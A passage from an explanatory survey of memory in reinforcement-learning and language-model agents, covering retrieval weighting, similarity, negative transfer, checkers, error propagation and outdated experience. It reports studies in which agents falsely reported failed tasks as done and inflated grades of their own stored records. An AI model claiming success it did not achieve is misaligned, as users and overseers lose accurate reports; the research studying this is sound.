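| **Estimate** | | **6.6** | | | **−1.1** | |

When the stored cases are near, the closest one dominates and the estimate is about 6.6. When they are all far away, their shares are almost equal, and the estimate of −1.1 is close to the plain average of −1.3. This second estimate is little more than a guess, but it looks as solid as the first. The total weight would have revealed the problem, because it is about a hundred times smaller when the cases are far away, but normalising removes that difference.

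Pritzel and colleagues chose this formula partly to keep one record from getting all the weight when every record is far away. A common alternative, the Gaussian weight exp(−d²), would give 72% of the weight to the closest of the three far cases and produce an estimate of about 8.5. The inverse-distance formula spreads the weight more evenly, but it gives the agent no signal that nothing in its memory is relevant.

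The neural version improved on the tabular version in other ways. Its network learns from rewards how to turn each screen into a list of numbers, so it can pick out the few pixels that matter and ignore a scrolling background. Stored values can fall as well as rise, because a repeat visit moves the old value partway towards the new estimate. The table shows the median score over 57 Atari games, where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player's score.

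| Frames played | Neural Episodic Control | Model-Free Episodic Control | DQN | DQN with Prioritised Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 16.7% | 12.8% | −0.7% | −2.4% |
| 10 million | 54.6% | 45.4% | 15.7% | 22.4% |
| 40 million | 83.3% | 61.9% | 52.7% | 89.0% |

DQN is a standard method that stores learned values in a network's weights, and Prioritised Replay trains it more often on the most informative experiences. DQN with Prioritised Replay overtook the episodic agents only at 40 million frames, or 185 hours of play. Its mean score was then 332%, compared with 145% for Neural Episodic Control. Memory helped the episodic agents learn faster at first, which matters most when experience is scarce, but it did not give them the best final scores.

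### The same step in language-model agents

A language-model agent usually looks up its cases with an *embedding* model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The agent's harness embeds the new task, compares it with every stored record, and copies the closest few into the model's context. The usual measure is cosine similarity, u·v / (|u||v|) for two lists u and v, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes this from the more familiar retrieval of documents because the records are past trajectories that guide actions, not texts that supply facts. The model then reads the cases and works out its own response, without a formula to combine them.

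*Memento* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a research agent that works this way. After each task, the agent stores the task, its plan and whether the plan succeeded. For a new task, it retrieves the most similar cases and gives them to a model that writes the plan. On a collection of questions that require web research, the average F1 score, which measures overlap with the reference answer, was 59.9 with no cases, 63.6 with one, 64.5 with four and 63.9 with 32. Most of the benefit came from the first case. Cases from four sets of questions also improved results on three other sets, written in different styles, by 4.7 to 9.6 percentage points.

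Another of their experiments makes the memory look less important. Over five rounds of practice, the agent's accuracy rose from 79.8% to 84.9% with similarity-based memory, but it also rose from 78.7% to 84.5% with no case memory. Most of the improvement between rounds must have had another cause.

A search for the four closest cases has the same weakness as normalised weights, since it returns four cases however remote they are.

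### What similarity should measure

On the night of the closed ramp, the records most similar to the present scene may be of a hundred open ramps, also at night and with cones nearby. Zheng, Wolf and colleagues (2025) write in *Flexible Prefrontal Control over Hippocampal Episodic Memory for Goal-Directed Generalization* that "what is relevant is not always similar". They trained an agent to find a hidden platform in small grid mazes, each with its own identifying code. When the agent returned to a maze with the same code, searching by raw similarity helped it find the platform in fewer steps. The researchers then altered the codes between visits, always by the same transformation, so that raw similarity no longer pointed to the right memory. An agent that learned how to label and search its memories did better then. Zheng and colleagues modelled the learned part on the prefrontal cortex,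 which is thought to select useful memories and suppress irrelevant ones.

Text embeddings can also match cases on surface features. *A Benchmark for Procedural Memory Retrieval in Language Agents* (2025) tested whether a search could find records of the same procedure carried out on different objects. The score, which measures how near the top of the list the relevant records appear, fell from 84% in familiar contexts to 59% in new ones. The embedding models treated a procedure as an unordered set of words, which makes "unlock the door, then take the key" hard to tell from "take the key, then unlock the door". When the search used summaries of the procedures written by a language model, the score fell by only 11 points in new contexts.

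One remedy is to compare something more informative than the raw record:

- *Remember Me, Refine Me* (2025) compares the new task with a note, stored alongside each record, on when to use it.
- *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) adds the first observation to the task's instructions before embedding them. This helps to separate tasks that have the same goal but different starting points, as "take the next exit" does with and without cones across the ramp.
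- *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) compares graphs that represent the scene. A household agent can then retrieve a cutting sequence from making a sandwich and use it for a burger.

Alternatively, a language model can make the comparison. In *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026), embeddings found similar tasks but not necessarily tasks with similar errors. When GPT-5.2 ranked the stored lessons taking those errors into account, the agent did better at most of the lesson counts tested, reaching 56.1% success with 20 lessons. Ranking with a language model becomes inefficient for longer lists, so *Retrieved but not ranked* (2026) uses embeddings to find ten candidates and a language model to pick the best. The language model can't recover a record that the embeddings missed.

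An agent can also learn from results which cases are relevant. Zhou and colleagues trained a small network to predict whether a given case would help with a given task, then retrieved the cases with the highest predictions. After five rounds, accuracy was 85.4%, half a percentage point higher than with similarity alone.

*MemQ* (Liao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives each memory a learned value that rises when tasks that used the memory succeed. Part of the credit goes to older memories that were in the context when the agent created that memory. The agent ranks memories by a weighted sum of similarity and learned value. On a coding benchmark, ranking by similarity alone solved 42.9% of new tasks, ranking by value alone 45.7%, and the combination 51.4%. But a separate, simpler agent that retrieved by plain similarity solved 50.5%, so the advantage on that benchmark is doubtful. The average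 over five benchmarks is better evidence. It was 48.5% without memory, 51.4% with plain similarity and 56.2% with MemQ.

MemQ learns a single value for each memory, regardless of the task. A record that has helped at a hundred open ramps would therefore score highly at the closed one too. Zhou and colleagues' network avoids this in principle because it takes the case and the task together as input, but it would still need examples of closed ramps to learn the difference.

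### Leaving memory out

Sometimes an agent does better without its memory, a result known as *negative transfer*. In experiments by Liao and colleagues, plain similarity retrieval reduced success on data-science tasks from 44.0% to 41.1%. It also scored slightly lower than no memory on tasks that involved calling software functions, but the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. It helped on the other three benchmarks.

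A *gate* lets an agent ignore memories that are unlikely to help. MemQ requires a minimum similarity before it ranks anything, and if no memory reaches it, the agent treats the task as new and works without memory. The normalised formula only weighs cases relative to one another, whereas the gate tests how close each case is to the current situation. The gate still depends on a good measure of similarity. If the measure is appearance, memories of a hundred open ramps will pass the gate when the agent reaches the closed one. Recognising an unfamiliar situation also involves more than checking whether memory holds similar cases, and a later section covers this wider problem.

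The agent in *More Memory, Worse Agents* learns when to use its memory. It looks up similar earlier tasks, checks how they turned out under each way of using memory, including not using it, and chooses on that basis. If the embedding fails, the agent works without memory.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Task-Adaptive Retrieval via Hypernetwork*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2023) used a more gradual gate, in which one network sets the weights of the retrieval network according to the task. In the same state, the agent therefore retrieves different memories depending on whether it needs a key or an exit. The returns in those memories help train the agent's value estimates. On seven grid-world tasks learned together, the agent's average reward was 0.60, compared with 0.27 for the best alternative and 0.06 for the same learning method without memory. On three tasks, it scored slightly below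 the best alternative, 0.48 against 0.51.

The influence of memory in this design depends on the largest attention score, the share of the total weight that goes to the top-ranked memory. A memory can receive a large share because it is closer than the others, even if it is still distant. In the Gaussian example, the closest of three distant cases received 72%. The agent uses its memory only during training. Once deployed, it acts from its learned weights alone, which saves search time but prevents it from using anything recorded since.

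### Storing failures

The max rule discards a failure whenever the same action in the same state has ever gone better. Miao (2026), in *Learning From Failures*, does the opposite and builds a memory entirely from failures. When a simulated robot falls or collides with something, the agent stores the last few steps that led there. At each later step, it draws several candidate actions from its policy, typically 5 or 10, and retrieves past failures from states within a set distance of the present one. It then scores each candidate:

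S = D − λρ

D is the candidate's distance from the retrieved failures, ρ is the risk predicted by a network trained on the stored failures, and λ is the weight given to that risk. The agent takes the action with the highest score.

Miao added this memory to three learning methods on four simulated robots. On average, it improved sample efficiency (how little practice the agent needs to reach a given score) by 33%, with a range from 2% to 62%. In one humanoid test, early training episodes lasted an average of 829 steps out of a maximum of 1,000, compared with 431 without the memory. The robot has to fall before it has anything to store, which does little harm in simulation but is unacceptable beside a work crew. A dangerous action can also be far from every recorded failure simply because nobody has tried it.

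Language-model agents more often store failures alongside successes. Zhou and colleagues keep failed plans with a label, while Liao and colleagues have a model write a reflection on what went wrong. Even then, the search may not return a useful mixture. In a game, for instance, the eight positions most like the present one may all come from games that the agent lost. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) addresses this by taking about half of its eight cases from successes and half from other outcomes, and filling any empty places with the next most similar cases. The model must also be able to tell how each case turned out, because agents tend to repeat the output of a record that resembles the new task (*experience-following*) and may copy a failed plan that has no label.

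## Deciding which experience to keep when nobody has checked it

An agent that works alone usually has to decide whether to store a run before anyone has checked it. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* that the more closely a new task matches a retrieved record, the more the agent's output resembles the recorded one. They call this *experience-following*. It helps when the record is right, but when the record is wrong, the agent is more likely to repeat the mistake.

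### Four rules for adding records

Xiong and colleagues tested three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. One writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records. Another plans a car's path over the next three seconds in recorded driving scenes. The third identifies the type of attack in samples of network traffic. Each agent began with 100 or 180 stored records, worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks, and retrieved one to four records per task.

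The agent could add no new records, every run, the runs a language model approved, or only the runs that matched the known correct answer. The table gives the share of tasks each agent got right.

| Rule for adding records | Health records | Driving | Intrusion detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Add everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Add what a model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
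| Add what matches the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Agents that added every experience to memory did worse than agents that added none, although the difference for intrusion detection was tiny. The driving agent ended up with 2,125 records instead of 180, and its success rate was eight points lower.

Keeping the records that a model approved had mixed results. For the health-records agent, approval was only the agent's own signal that it had finished the task, yet accuracy was nearly twice as high as with the fixed memory. For the driving agent, a model judged whether the planned path headed roughly towards the goal, stayed on drivable ground and avoided collisions. It approved almost as many records as the strict check (1,161 against 1,178), but the agent's success rate was 14 points lower, so the quality of the records must have mattered more than their number.

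Xiong and colleagues present the strict rule as a stand-in for a human reviewer, but it compares each run with the answer key, so it is closer to an upper limit than to something a deployed agent could use. For the driving agent, it uses the same error threshold as the final score. The trends were similar when the driving agent ran on two larger models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

### How one bad record becomes many

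Suppose a car on a closed ramp steered through a gap in the cones, met nobody, and stored the run as a success. The next car at a similar ramp retrieves that run and does the same. The memory then holds two records of driving through a gap, so a search at a third ramp is more likely to return one of them. Xiong and colleagues call this *error propagation*.

To measure the effect of errors in stored plans, researchers let the driving agent retrieve the same cases as before but replaced each stored plan with the correct path. The agent immediately did better with the corrected plans, and the gap kept growing under the rules that added everything or relied on a model's approval, as errors built up in the uncorrected memory. Under the strict rule the gap shrank, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did slightly better with its own checked plans than with the correct ones. In another test, random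 errors in the starting records made performance drop rapidly within 500 tasks, even though the agent added nothing to memory.

Deleting records afterwards can repair some of the damage. Xiong and colleagues tried deleting records that the agent had rarely or never retrieved in the last 200 or 300 tasks. They also tried deleting a record once the agent had retrieved it at least five times and the tasks that used it had gone badly on average.

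| | Health records | Driving | Intrusion detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strict checker:** no deletion | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| Delete by use | 39.0% | 50.9% | 61.8% |
| Delete by results | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |
| Both | 42.9% | 49.8% | 63.5% |
| **Model as checker:** no deletion | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Delete by use | 30.3% | 36.4% | 59.6% |
| Delete by results | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% |
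| Both | 29.5% | 35.6% | 53.8% |

Deleting stored records based on their results helped all three agents when the checker was reliable. Many of the deleted records were poor examples because they resembled new tasks but did not lead to similar outputs. When a model did the checking, the same rule lowered the intrusion-detection agent's score by more than seven points, because a checker that misjudges results also deletes good records.

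Deleting records based on how much they are used requires no judge. It removed more than half of the records in every case and never lowered scores by more than 1.5 points. But these scores are averages over common tasks. In a high-stakes setting, the rule would delete the only record of a closed ramp if no car encountered another closed ramp within the period.

### Storing lessons as well as records

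Many agents also store abstractions of their past runs, such as rules and summaries. *More Memory, Worse Agents* describes how this could create a longer loop, called *error reproduction*. A faulty rule shapes a run, the agent stores the run, and the model later infers a new rule with the same fault from that run. Deleting the original rule doesn't break the loop, because the runs it shaped are still in memory.

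The proposed remedy is to store only trajectories and their outcomes. For each task, the agent either reads the retrieved trajectories directly or first turns them into guidance, such as a plan based on successes or warnings from failures. It discards any guidance when the task ends.

The researchers tested this on three text-based benchmarks covering household chores (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and school science experiments (ScienceWorld). They used three open-weight models and ran ten rounds, each with 50 practice tasks followed by a test on separate tasks with the memory frozen. Across the nine combinations of model and benchmark, the average success rate was 59.9% with temporary lessons written on demand, 53.5% with stored trajectories, 49.0% with stored abstractions and 49.3% with both kinds of record. Writing lessons on demand took about nine model calls per task, no more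 than the other methods.

Agents did better on average with every kind of memory than with no memory, despite the paper's title. An agent without memory of earlier tasks averaged about 41%, and agents using stored abstractions did better than it in all nine combinations.

The system with temporary lessons also learns which kind of guidance to use, so the averages do not isolate the effect of discarding the lessons. A closer comparison gave the agent the same kind of on-demand guidance and changed only whether the agent kept it for later tasks.

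| Model | Benchmark | Lessons discarded | Lessons kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | Household chores | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout | Shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Household chores | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Discarding the lessons helped in all four cases. The evidence that errors pass from one lesson to the next is weaker. In most of the six settings, lessons with a poorly performing "parent" were more likely to perform poorly, by as much as 55 percentage points. But an agent may retrieve some lessons mainly for hard tasks, which would make those lessons look worse than they are, and the researchers treat the result as an association only. They also acknowledge that temporary guidance can still influence later lessons through the stored trajectories, and that discarding every lesson loses the reliable ones too. They have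 not tested the design on other kinds of task or over longer periods.

An agent can write faulty lessons even when every record it draws on is correct. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, chose 19 grid puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory. They gave the model the correct solutions and had it update its lessons after each puzzle. By the tenth round, it solved only 52.6% of the same puzzles. When it instead wrote its lessons from the whole set at once, it still solved all 19.

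To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues restricted what the model could do at each update. Accuracy on a larger stream of puzzles was 43.2% when the model could rewrite old lessons, 64.0% when it could add and delete lessons but not edit them, 70.0% when it could only add lessons without seeing the old ones, and 76.6% when it kept the raw solutions and wrote no lessons. Rewriting a lesson tends to remove the conditions under which it applies. The model also merged lessons from different kinds of puzzle, especially when it had to write new ones after every batch.

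### The case for lessons

The usual argument for abstractions is that they apply to tasks unlike any in the memory. In their survey *From Storage to Experience*, Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe agent memory as progressing from stored trajectories to corrected ones and finally to general rules, which an agent can use without finding a matching trajectory. They do not compare the stages' performance, and say that differences between the original studies would make such a comparison misleading.

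In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran a coding agent on six benchmarks, from short programming exercises to machine-learning research, and stored its experience in four formats. For each benchmark, the agent could retrieve only memories from the other benchmarks. With GPT-5-mini, the average share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts was 52.3% without memory, 53.4% with raw trajectories, 53.8% with extracted workflows, 54.6% with summaries and 56.0% with general insights.

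Trajectories reduced success on two of the six benchmarks. In one case, the agent followed the commands in a trajectory from another benchmark and got an error. A more general insight, such as checking how a program will score the answer before writing any code, still applied. Kim and colleagues also found that the least task-specific insights did slightly better than the most specific ones (53.4% against 52.3%).

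These differences are small, and one benchmark contributes a lot to them. Its scores change in steps of about 8.3 points, which suggests that the largest improvement from insights came from solving one more task. The consistent ordering of the four formats is better evidence than any single difference.

Other results from 2026 are consistent with this. *LifeMem* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) groups trajectories that share an underlying workflow before extracting skills from them, and reports better transfer to other tasks and less forgetting. In *MemTransfer* (2026), which compares six forms of memory in a simulated warehouse, success with summaries varied less when the agent started from a new place. Replacing relevant demonstrations with histories of other tasks reduced success for an agent that relied on stored episodes.

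### What could reconcile the results

**Task similarity** is probably the main reason for the disagreement. In *More Memory, Worse Agents* and most of Zhang and colleagues' tests, the stored runs came from the same kinds of task the agent was tested on. Raw trajectories from similar tasks contain details that still apply, and a summary can only lose them. Kim and colleagues excluded runs that came from the benchmark they were testing on, so many of the details in the remaining runs were misleading. For example, a car's record of one closed ramp may help it at another, but a general lesson about checking for closures is more likely to help at a closed bridge.

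**How often the agent rewrites its lessons** also matters. Kim and colleagues' agent wrote its lessons once, before the test, and never learned from runs that those lessons had shaped, so errors could not build up. Zhang and colleagues' model also did well when it wrote its lessons in one go.

**Model strength** explains some of the difference in the size of the losses. In the table above, keeping lessons lowered Llama-4-Scout's scores by 28 and 12 points, but lowered the stronger Qwen model's by only 3 and 7. Accuracy can still fall with stronger models, though. When Zhang and colleagues let a coding agent manage its own memory over 400 steps, accuracy peaked and then fell with all four recent models they tested. With GPT-5.5, it fell from 80% to 68%, below the 78% achieved without memory. With Claude Sonnet 5, it fell from 58% to 48%, still above the 40% achieved without memory.

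Better checking improves lessons but does not explain the disagreement. In an experiment with 30 app-operation tasks, success was 23% without stored skills, 40% with correct skills and 20% with deliberately wrong ones. Success on the shopping benchmark also rose from 38.7% to 46.0% when GPT-5.5 screened new lessons before they were stored. But when the screened lessons were permanently added to the system that used temporary lessons, its success fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. Zhang and colleagues' lessons deteriorated even with perfect solutions, while Kim and colleagues' lessons helped even though GPT-5-mini's own judgement was the only check on the runs behind them.

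The safer default is to keep the original trajectories and their outcomes, and treat the lessons drawn from them as replaceable. If a lesson turns out to be wrong, the agent can then write another from the evidence, which it couldn't do if the lesson had replaced the record. But raw records keep growing, so an agent that runs for years will need some abstraction. Zhang and colleagues suggest abstracting selectively and with a delay, instead of forcing an update after every task.

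### Choosing a checker

Even a fairly good checker can let mostly bad records into memory if the agent seldom succeeds. Suppose a checker approves 90% of good runs and 30% of bad ones. If the agent succeeds at half its tasks, a quarter of the approved runs are bad. If it succeeds at only a tenth, three-quarters are bad. The share of bad records is therefore highest in the situations the agent handles worst, which are often the unfamiliar ones.

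*Another model* is the easiest checker to run at scale, though it requires extra model calls for each task. Its main weakness is that it may make the same mistakes as the agent. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) describes this using three numbers for each record: its true value U, the agent's own grade r, and the checker's grade V. The agent's bias is r − U and the checker's error is V − U. The checker can correct the memory only if V follows U closely and its errors are not correlated with the agent's bias.

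If the search favours records with high grades, inflated grades also make it retrieve bad records more often. Asadolahi and colleagues show that inflating the grade of wrong records by b can multiply their share of retrievals by up to e^(b/T), where a smaller T means a stronger preference for high grades. For b = 0.8 and T = 0.5, their share can grow by a factor of up to about five. A search that ignores grades avoids this, but the model may still rely more on a bad record if it sees a high grade.

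Using a stronger model, a model from a different family or a panel of models to grade experience did not fix the inflated grades in the memories studied. Evidence that doesn't depend on a model's judgement, such as the result of running a program or looking up a source, can correct them. On a benchmark where agents answer questions by writing database queries, accuracy was 52.4% without memory, 54.0% with self-graded memory and 56.9% when an independent signal lowered the inflated grades.

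A system can also treat the checker's verdict as provisional. In *MemGuard* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a model scores each run on whether it completed the task, fits the evidence, executed properly and is likely to generalise. A record becomes active only if its overall score is at least 0.70 out of 1 and the checker's confidence is at least 0.60. Borderline runs get further checks, and lessons from failures go into a separate store of warnings. The scores stay with the record and affect whether the agent later retrieves, merges or archives it. MemGuard worked better than using the same checker once as a filter in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The checker still has only the information the agent had, so it can miss an error that left no trace in the run.

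Human reviewers can notice problems that automatic checks miss. In *When Not to Write Memory* (2026), human review rejected all 11 candidate memories that an automatic gate had passed. The apparent evidence for them was boilerplate text that many runs shared because they used the same tools. Eleven cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that repetition across runs is not always independent confirmation. But human review is slow, and nobody can review every trip by a large fleet. Xiong and colleagues also point out that some faulty records are unavoidable even with human inspection, since a planned path always differs somewhat from the ideal one.

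*Ground truth*, meaning a known correct answer or a measured outcome, is easy to use when it exists, as it does in simulators and in software with good tests. Most deployed agents don't have it. An outcome can also mislead, as with the lucky pass through the cones that the max rule preserved. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* warns that an agent's reflection can turn an accidental success into a lasting rule. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) connects this risk to earlier research showing that people also judge decisions by how they turned out.

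A checker that uses only outcomes will approve every run in which the car drives through the gap and happens to miss the work crew. To reject those runs, the checker has to evaluate the decision using what the car could observe at the time, including the closure sign.

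## Checking that old experience still applies

A record that was correct when an agent stored it can mislead the agent later if the world has changed or the new task has different rules. *Invalidation Contracts for Cross-Episode Agent Memory* (2026) points out that agents decide only once, when they store a software call, whether it is valid, and that nothing in the interface indicates when it stops being valid. Web services have long labelled data with how long a caller may keep it, but the suggestions on how to make a call, which are what agents store, have no such label.

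### A service that changes without notice

Suppose an agent books a meeting through a calendar service and lists the participants in a field called "attendees". The service later renames the field "guests". For the next meeting, the agent fills in "attendees" again. The service accepts the request but ignores the unknown field, so it stores a meeting with no participants. The agent then tells the user that the meeting is scheduled.

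In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They built a small calendar, task list and mail client, each in two versions that differed in one detail: a field's name, the allowed values or the meaning of a number, such as whether priority 1 is the highest or the lowest. The services gave the same reply to correct and outdated requests, but the agent could always search the current documentation or read back what the service had stored.

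The experiment had three arms with the same final tasks. Before the final task, agents did no other task, a task on the same version (valid experience), or a task on the other version (outdated experience). They did these earlier tasks themselves, and only successful attempts counted, so even the outdated experience was correct at the time. Six models ran 12,624 episodes across all the experiments. The table gives the share of final tasks completed correctly.

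| Where the agent could learn of the change | No experience | Valid experience | Outdated experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere: the documentation gave a number's range but not its meaning | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| New field or value, in the documentation only | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| New field or value, also in the tool definition the agent was given | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| New meaning of a number, in the documentation only | 88% | 100% | 42% |

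In the first row, the documentation was incomplete, so agents without experience had to guess, and they were right whenever the service happened to match their default. Agents with experience had a rule instead, which was always right before the change and wrong after it. In the third row, the agents didn't need to guess or search because the definition they were given listed "guests", but about half of those with outdated experience still failed.

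Experience made agents much less likely to search the documentation before their first write. Without experience, they did so in every run where only the documentation listed the fields, and in 70% of runs where the meaning of a number had changed. With experience, whether valid or outdated, they did so in at most 6% of runs. One model noticed that a field was missing from the current definition and used it anyway, reasoning: "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same."

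When the documentation was complete, 347 of the 348 failed runs with outdated experience ended with the agent reporting that the task was done. A memory that relied on the agent's report would store nearly all of these failures as successes.

More experience made the problem worse. Success with outdated experience fell from 46% after one earlier task to 33% after three and 26% after ten, while success with valid experience stayed at 97% or above.

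How much outdated experience lowered success depended on how the agent kept it. Xu and colleagues also set final tasks that required information from an earlier task, such as who "my review panel" was. Outdated experience lowered success by 53 percentage points when the earlier task was still in the conversation, 30 when the agent had saved a script with a note, 27 when it had a memory file and 20 when it retrieved notes. In these tasks, outdated experience was still much better than none, as agents without any succeeded at most 10% of the time. Agents with outdated experience usually remembered the right people but put them in the wrong field.

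### Remedies and their price

Xu and colleagues tried several additions to the final task for agents with outdated experience. A "call" in this table is one request to the language model. Agents with valid experience needed about three calls per task.

| Addition | Complete documentation: success | Calls | Incomplete documentation: success | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 4.0 | 23% | 4.8 |
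| Version number and update notice | 50% | 3.9 | not tested | |
| Standing instruction to read the documentation before writing | 29% | 4.0 | not tested | |
| The same instruction next to the request | 99% | 3.7 | 25% | 5.1 |
| Service returns the stored object after each write | 79% | 4.6 | not tested | |
| Instruction to read back the result and correct it | 91% | 6.5 | 69% | 10.6 |

Announcing the change barely helped because few agents acted on it. The notice gave the date of the update and referred them to the documentation, but the share that searched before writing rose only from 4% to 7%. Agents that didn't search knew that something had changed but not what, so they had only their old call to rely on.

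The position of an instruction mattered more than its wording. With the standing instruction, 98% of agents searched the documentation during the earlier task, but only 4% did so during the final one. When the same instruction was placed next to the request, every agent searched. Searching didn't help when the documentation lacked the answer. When the stored experience was still valid, searching increased the calls per task from 2.9 to 3.6 and the amount of text the model had to read by 40%.

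Reading back the result was the only remedy that worked with both kinds of documentation, but it took more than twice as many calls as a task with valid experience. The agents usually made the outdated call first, then saw the error and corrected it. That is fine for a calendar entry, but the check comes too late once an email has been sent or a car has driven through the cones.

The services were small and artificial, each had a single change, and the six models did not include the strongest from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Results also varied widely between models. With complete documentation and the new fields in the tool definition, Qwen3.8-Flash read back every write and always succeeded, while MiniMax-M3 never read back its writes and succeeded 5% of the time.

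### Why earlier studies could miss it

Researchers often write the history they give an agent. Xu and colleagues compared such histories with the agents' own. Agents with outdated experience succeeded in 88% of tasks when the researchers' history ended with a step that read back the stored result, 58% when it lacked that step, and 46% when the history came from the agents' own earlier task. When the step was included, agents copied it along with the outdated call, and 84% of them read back what they had written.

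A careful researcher is likely to write a careful history, which makes the agent look more careful than it is. In this experiment, a test using the history that included the checking step would have found only about a fifth of the real loss.

### Stronger models over longer runs

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*, tested 20 models, including several of the strongest, on 352 tasks in 18 simulated applications, such as railway ticketing and hospital appointments. The tasks came in sequences of 16 to 32, each with one to three unannounced changes. A limited budget kept the agent from rediscovering everything each time.

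Experience helped a lot in these longer sequences. The best model, Gemini-4-Argon, averaged 81 points out of 100 with its memory and 26 without. On the first task after a change, it averaged 50 with memory. Xu and colleagues measured only the task right after a change, and in most of their tests the changed detail was the main thing an agent could learn from experience. In Huang and colleagues' sequences, most of what the agent knew stayed true.

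The agents were weakest at updating what they had stored. After the first affected task, no model had correctly recorded more than 37.63% of the changed information. Huang and colleagues also followed 487 cases in which the agent's memory had been right before the change. In these cases, the agents had recorded 21% of the replacement facts after one affected task and 65% after four, while keeping about 90% of the facts that were still true.

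### When the task changes

Experience can also mislead an agent when it moves to a different task, even if nothing has been updated. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (Wu, Passenger and Song, 2026) studies an agent that plays games without instructions and keeps what it learns in scripts and notes. In one game, the action that brings two markers together on level 4 moves them apart on level 5, and the direction reverses again on level 6. In all three runs with Claude Opus 5, the agent applied the level 4 direction on level 5. The record of level 4 could not have exposed the mistake, because the direction was correct on that level.

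The agent's notes were poorly suited to catching such errors because it added corrections without removing the claims they replaced. In another game, the notes contained a correct description of the player, a mistaken "correction" and a later return to the first version, none marked as withdrawn. By contrast, across seven runs with three models, the agent abandoned 74% of the scripts it had written before a level change. This did little harm because the harness kept a full log that the agent could use to work things out again.

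In *MemTransfer*, the warehouse comparison, a fixed vision-language model uses expert demonstrations to find items. The researchers separately tested moving its starting point and blocking an aisle on a route it had been shown, always leaving another way through. The table gives the share of 100 tasks completed with each of the six forms of memory, using one demonstration per task in the first two columns and four in the last two.

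| Form of memory | Same start as the demonstration | New start | New start, four demonstrations | New start, aisle blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent steps only | 15% | 22% | 22% | 10% |
| Full demonstrations | 95% | 47% | 48% | 28% |
| Retrieved segments of demonstrations | 100% | 52% | 66% | 37% |
| Summary of places and routes | 43% | 44% | 44% | 17% |
| General navigation knowledge | 15% | 20% | 17% | 4% |
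| Summary plus general knowledge | 39% | 38% | not tested | not tested |

The summary still worked from a new starting point because the shelves had not moved, but it did badly when an aisle was blocked because part of its route information was now false. Agents with the summary tried to enter the blocked passage in 80% of tasks and completed only 15% of those. Agents with demonstrations completed about 30% of the tasks in which they ran into the blockage. A designer who tested only new starting points would have concluded that the summary was the robust choice. These results come from one model in one warehouse, and the agent could not update its stored memory during a task.

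For coding agents, Kim and colleagues examined tasks that the agent solved without memory but failed with memories from other benchmarks. They sorted these cases of negative transfer into three classes:

- *Misleading resemblance.* A memory from a superficially similar task gives the agent wrong assumptions about the new one.
- *False confidence from checking.* A memory about testing leads the agent to trust its own shallow checks and miss the formal requirements.
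- *Good practice in the wrong place.* The agent applies a routine that usually works even though it conflicts with the new task. In one case, it carried a way of writing files in the language R over to C++.

Having a language model select or rewrite memories at retrieval time helped only a little, and less than plain similarity search did. On three benchmarks, the agent solved 58.4% of tasks without memory, 63.0% with plain similarity search, 59.8% when a model picked the most helpful memories from a list of 20, and 60.8% when a model rewrote the memories to fit the task.

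A mismatched memory does not always cause an error. In *Procedural Memory Under Change*, Cao (2026) gave a small model a shopping procedure that adds up the cheapest item in each category, then set tasks where the procedure no longer fitted, such as when a discount made a more expensive pair cheaper overall. In 32 runs, including some without memory for comparison, the model never made the errors that Cao had predicted from the old procedure. The prompt contained all the facts the model needed, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because Xu and colleagues' agents also had the new field name in view and often ignored it. However, those agents had their own successful call to copy, whereas Cao's model had only a general description. Cao tested one small model, once per condition, so the result shows that agents can avoid harm from a mismatched memory but not how often they do.

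### Recording when a lesson held

The simplest safeguard is to store each lesson with the conditions under which it applies. *CounterMem* (Pu, Tang and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that responds to a failed action by testing small edits to it from the same starting point. The agent stores an edit that works, along with its conditions. For example, an agent asked for people aged "at least 18" might wrongly query a database for ages above 18. It would then store the correction with a note that it applies only when the request includes the boundary value.

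Pu and colleagues then set look-alike tasks in which the old correction would be wrong, such as a request for people strictly above 18. The rate of harmful memory use, where a record made the outcome worse, was 11.8% with the stored conditions and 34.2% without them. In another test, they paired valid corrections with the wrong decisions, which lowered scores by about one point. Properly matched corrections had raised scores by 18.5 points for one type of agent and 8.2 for another.

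The method needs a task that can be reset and an automatic checker, so it suits code and mathematics better than driving. Stored conditions also help only if the agent can tell whether they hold now. The agent could not learn from them that a calendar service had renamed a field overnight, and Pu and colleagues acknowledge that their records can become outdated when tools change.

### Turning fixed values into parameters

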